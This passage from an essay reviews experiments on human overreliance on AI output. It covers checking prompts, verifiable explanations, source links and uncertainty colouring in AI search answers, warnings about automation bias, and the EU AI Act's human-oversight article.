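- The assumptions group (45 people) picked at least one step of the plan and worked out what the AI had assumed, choosing from a list or writing their own answer.
- The what-if group (50) picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed.
- A third group (59) completed both prompts, one after the other.
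- The comparison group (60) just clicked "Proceed".

Overreliance was lowest among people given the assumptions prompt and highest among those given the what-if prompt, who overrelied slightly more than people given no prompt. Only the difference between the assumptions and what-if groups was statistically significant, and the reported effect size implies a gap of at most about 19 percentage points. The experiment therefore did not establish that the assumptions prompt was better than no prompt, although the abstract presents it as the most effective way to reduce overreliance.

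The assumptions group also rejected sound output least often, although the differences between groups were not significant. The prompt therefore doesn't seem to have worked by making people more suspicious of everything.

One of the paper's analyses appears to contradict these results. After adjusting for differences between participants and tasks, it puts accuracy at 33% in the assumptions group and 52% in the group with no prompt. The analysis probably counted mistakes as correct answers, because it ranks all four groups in the reverse order of the main results. It also implies that people judged flawed plans more accurately than sound ones, the opposite of the main results. If the coding was reversed, the adjusted figures would be 67% with the assumptions prompt and 48% with no prompt. Even then, the paper gives two very different p-values for the comparison, .002 and .33.

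The prompts required little extra effort, since overall workload did not differ significantly between the groups. People who completed both prompts rated them as more helpful than people who completed only one, but did not rely significantly less on flawed output. As in the 2021 experiment, users' opinions did not reliably indicate what reduced misplaced reliance.

The assumptions prompt may have had an advantage because all the errors were in the plans, and the prompt sent people back to the plan. In separate interviews, one participant who was unsure how to check a draft used the prompt to notice that the AI had assumed access to information it did not have. The prompt might help less with errors that appear only in the finished text, such as invented quotations. The what-if prompt did poorly, although it should have helped if people mainly needed to slow down. This result fits better with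 Parasuraman and Manzey's view that errors get through when people's attention is elsewhere.

### Explanations that people can check

Explanations can increase overreliance because people take them as a sign that the system is reliable. Ghosh and colleagues cite earlier research in which explanations failed to reduce overreliance and sometimes increased it by raising users' confidence in the system.

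Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues argued in 2023 that explanations had often failed to reduce overreliance because checking them took too much effort. Across five experiments, 731 people tried to find the exit from a maze with help from a simulated AI. A large maze is slow to solve unaided, but people can easily check whether a drawn route reaches the exit. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard to solve and the explanation was easy to check. Larger rewards also reduced it, whereas payment alone did little in several later experiments with AI.

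Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,633 is tedious, for example, but if an assistant suggests 89 and 97, one multiplication confirms the answer. But no explanation would help someone check the colour of a team's uniform in a film they cannot look at.

The decision to check can be written as a comparison of costs and benefits. Let *q* be the chance that the answer is wrong, *c* the chance that checking would catch the error, *L* the loss from accepting it, and *k* the cost of checking. Ignoring the risk of overturning a right answer, checking is worthwhile when

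*q* × *c* × *L* > *k*.

Suppose an answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, checking would catch half of all errors, and a mistake would cost £100. Checking is then worth £5. If it takes half an hour and the user values their time at £20 an hour, it costs £10 and isn't worthwhile. An explanation that cuts the check to five minutes lowers the cost to about £1.67, which makes checking worthwhile. But if the explanation is so persuasive that the user puts the chance of an error at 1%, checking seems worth only 50p, and they will skip even the five-minute check.

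The maze experiments support the view that most reliance is reasonable, because people checked more when checking was easier or paid better. But a fluent explanation can make people misjudge how likely an error is. An explanation helps if it does more to make checking easier than to make it seem unnecessary.

*It Matters How You Say It* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) examines how the wording of advice affects people's judgments. The 98 participants judged whether 40 claims were true and could ask for a hint, which they did 77% of the time. The hints came in eight styles, including direct statements of the evidence, step-by-step explanations, questions about missing evidence and deliberately misleading arguments. Direct statements and step-by-step explanations were associated with the largest gains in accuracy. Participants preferred hints that redirected their attention to related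 context, but these did not improve accuracy the most.

The step-by-step hints drew on correct evidence, so these results show that people can learn from a good explanation, but not that explanations help them reject a bad answer. Each explanation style also appeared with a fixed set of only five claims, so differences between the claims could account for differences between the styles.

Even the misleading hints were followed by modest gains in accuracy. Sabouri and colleagues suggest that noticing bad advice made people examine the claim more carefully. It may also have made them more doubtful in general, which would have helped because 26 of the 40 claims were false. The researchers could tell these explanations apart by reporting accuracy on true and false claims separately.

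An explanation may expose an error only to someone who knows enough to recognise it. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, true arguments did better than false ones mainly among people who were already confident.

### Links, citations and uncertainty marking

Someone who can't judge an answer directly may look for signs that it is reliable. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) is the largest experiment on such signs. In March and April 2024, Li and Aral showed 4,927 Americans AI-written answers from Google to nine search queries, on topics such as gun control, vaccines and inflation. The wording of each answer stayed the same, but some groups saw extra features alongside it.

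Participants used seven-point scales to rate how accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy each answer was, and the average was their trust score. They also rated how willing they would be to share the answer with a friend. The table shows how each feature changed these scores compared with a plain AI answer.

| Feature | Trust | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| Links to sources | +0.09 | +0.12 |
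| Colours marking statements as more or less certain | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| Explanation of how AI search works | −0.01 (not significant) | +0.01 (not significant) |
| Percentage of users who found the information helpful | +0.02 (not significant) | +0.02 (not significant) |

The last row combines high and low percentages, which had opposite effects. Trust was 0.21 points lower when the percentage was between 5% and 35% than when it was between 65% and 95%. These percentages were random, so they contained no information about the answers.

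Links increased trust whether or not they worked. For seven of the queries, Li and Aral also made a version of the answer with one bad link, which was either broken or led to an irrelevant page. Trust was 0.02 points lower with the bad link. This difference was not significant, and the margin of error rules out a drop of much more than 0.05.

Most participants probably never discovered the bad link. People given links spent about six seconds longer on each answer than people without, but clicked only about one extra time for every three answers. Some people also don't use web search to check other sources when it is offered beside a chatbot. In the study by Yazan and colleagues, about a third of participants never used it to visit an ordinary website.

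Links also raised trust in an answer that was partly wrong. Asked how governments fight inflation, Google's AI included measures against deflation, such as cutting taxes and increasing spending, and cited an article about fighting deflation. The link could have alerted people to the mistake, but participants who saw the answer with its links trusted it significantly more than those who saw it without them. This supports the view that people defer too readily, although the effect was small, about a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale.

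The effect of uncertainty marking on trust depended on which colours people saw. Green meant Google had found similar content elsewhere, and orange meant it had found conflicting content or nothing relevant. Some answers had both colours and others only orange, and trust was 0.34 points lower with orange alone. If about half the answers had each kind of marking, orange alone reduced trust by about 0.33 points and the two colours together had almost no effect. Li and Aral conclude that marking reduces trust whether the AI's confidence is high or low, but these figures suggest that the green largely offset the orange.

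The experiment cannot show whether marking helps people tell correct statements from incorrect ones. Participants rated each answer as a whole, so they may have trusted the green statements more and the orange ones less, or just become warier of everything. Marking significantly reduced trust in both answers that the researchers knew contained errors (on inflation and vaccines), but also in three of the other seven. People with marked answers spent about five seconds less on each one, so the colours did not seem to prompt closer inspection, but these answers had no links and so gave people little to inspect.

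In principle, marking could greatly improve discrimination. Suppose a report contains 100 statements, 10 of them wrong, and a tool marks 7 of the wrong ones and 18 of the right ones. A reader who checks only the 25 marked statements could catch 7 of the 10 errors. But the other 3 are unmarked, and the reader may now be less likely to notice them, as seems to have happened with unmarked cancers in the study by Taib and colleagues.

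The marking also has to identify errors fairly well, which is difficult when a language model gives wrong answers without any sign of doubt. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training models to convey uncertainty accurately, for example by writing "I'm not sure". They note that current training may work against this, because human raters often prefer confident answers whether or not they are correct.

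### Warnings, training and the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers human oversight, refers to automation bias by name. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of this bias, understand the systems' limitations, interpret their output correctly and override it.

These requirements do not apply yet. They were due to apply to many high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, published on 24 July 2026 according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, postponed them. According to the law firm DLA Piper, the new date is 2 December 2027 for systems in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement. For AI in products already covered by EU product-safety law, it is 2 August 2028. The later date would usually apply to software that reads mammograms.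 Article 14 would not generally cover an ordinary chatbot conversation, such as the tenant's question about a deposit.

Awareness of automation bias may not be enough to prevent it. In their experiment comparing students who worked alone with students who worked in pairs, Linda Skitka and colleagues taught some participants about automation bias and the errors it causes. The training reduced commission errors but not omission errors. It may have led people to question the system's recommendations, which would not help when the system failed to raise an alert and there was no recommendation to question.

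General warnings have worked even less well. Students in the first cockpit experiment followed most of the aid's wrong recommendations despite a warning, and a warning did not weaken the false consensus effect in Krueger and Clement's experiment.

Another experiment by Colombatto and colleagues shows that omission errors can persist despite a warning. The researchers told all 200 participants that AI systems can make mistakes and suggested checking important information. Participants then planned four events and could ask for AI advice, which they did 81% of the time. The researchers had secretly removed one key step from each piece of advice. A language model scored each plan on whether it included the missing step and how much of a reference answer it covered.

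| | Plans made with advice | Plans made without advice |
|---|---|---|
| Included the missing step | 15% | 30% |
| Share of the model answer covered | 55% | 27% |

Plans made with advice were half as likely to include the step the advice left out, but covered twice as much of the model answer. The advice seems to have helped overall, as defenders of reliance would expect, but people overlooked what it omitted, as critics would expect. People chose whether to ask for advice, and those more confident in their planning asked less often, so the difference between the plans may also reflect differences in skill. Everyone received the warning, so the experiment cannot show whether it reduced omissions.

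People overseeing AI also need the means to check its output. A recruiter who suspects that software has rejected a good candidate needs the application and enough time to read it. Reading a sample of the rejected applications, including ones the software did not flag as doubtful, could also help the recruiter find good candidates the software missed.
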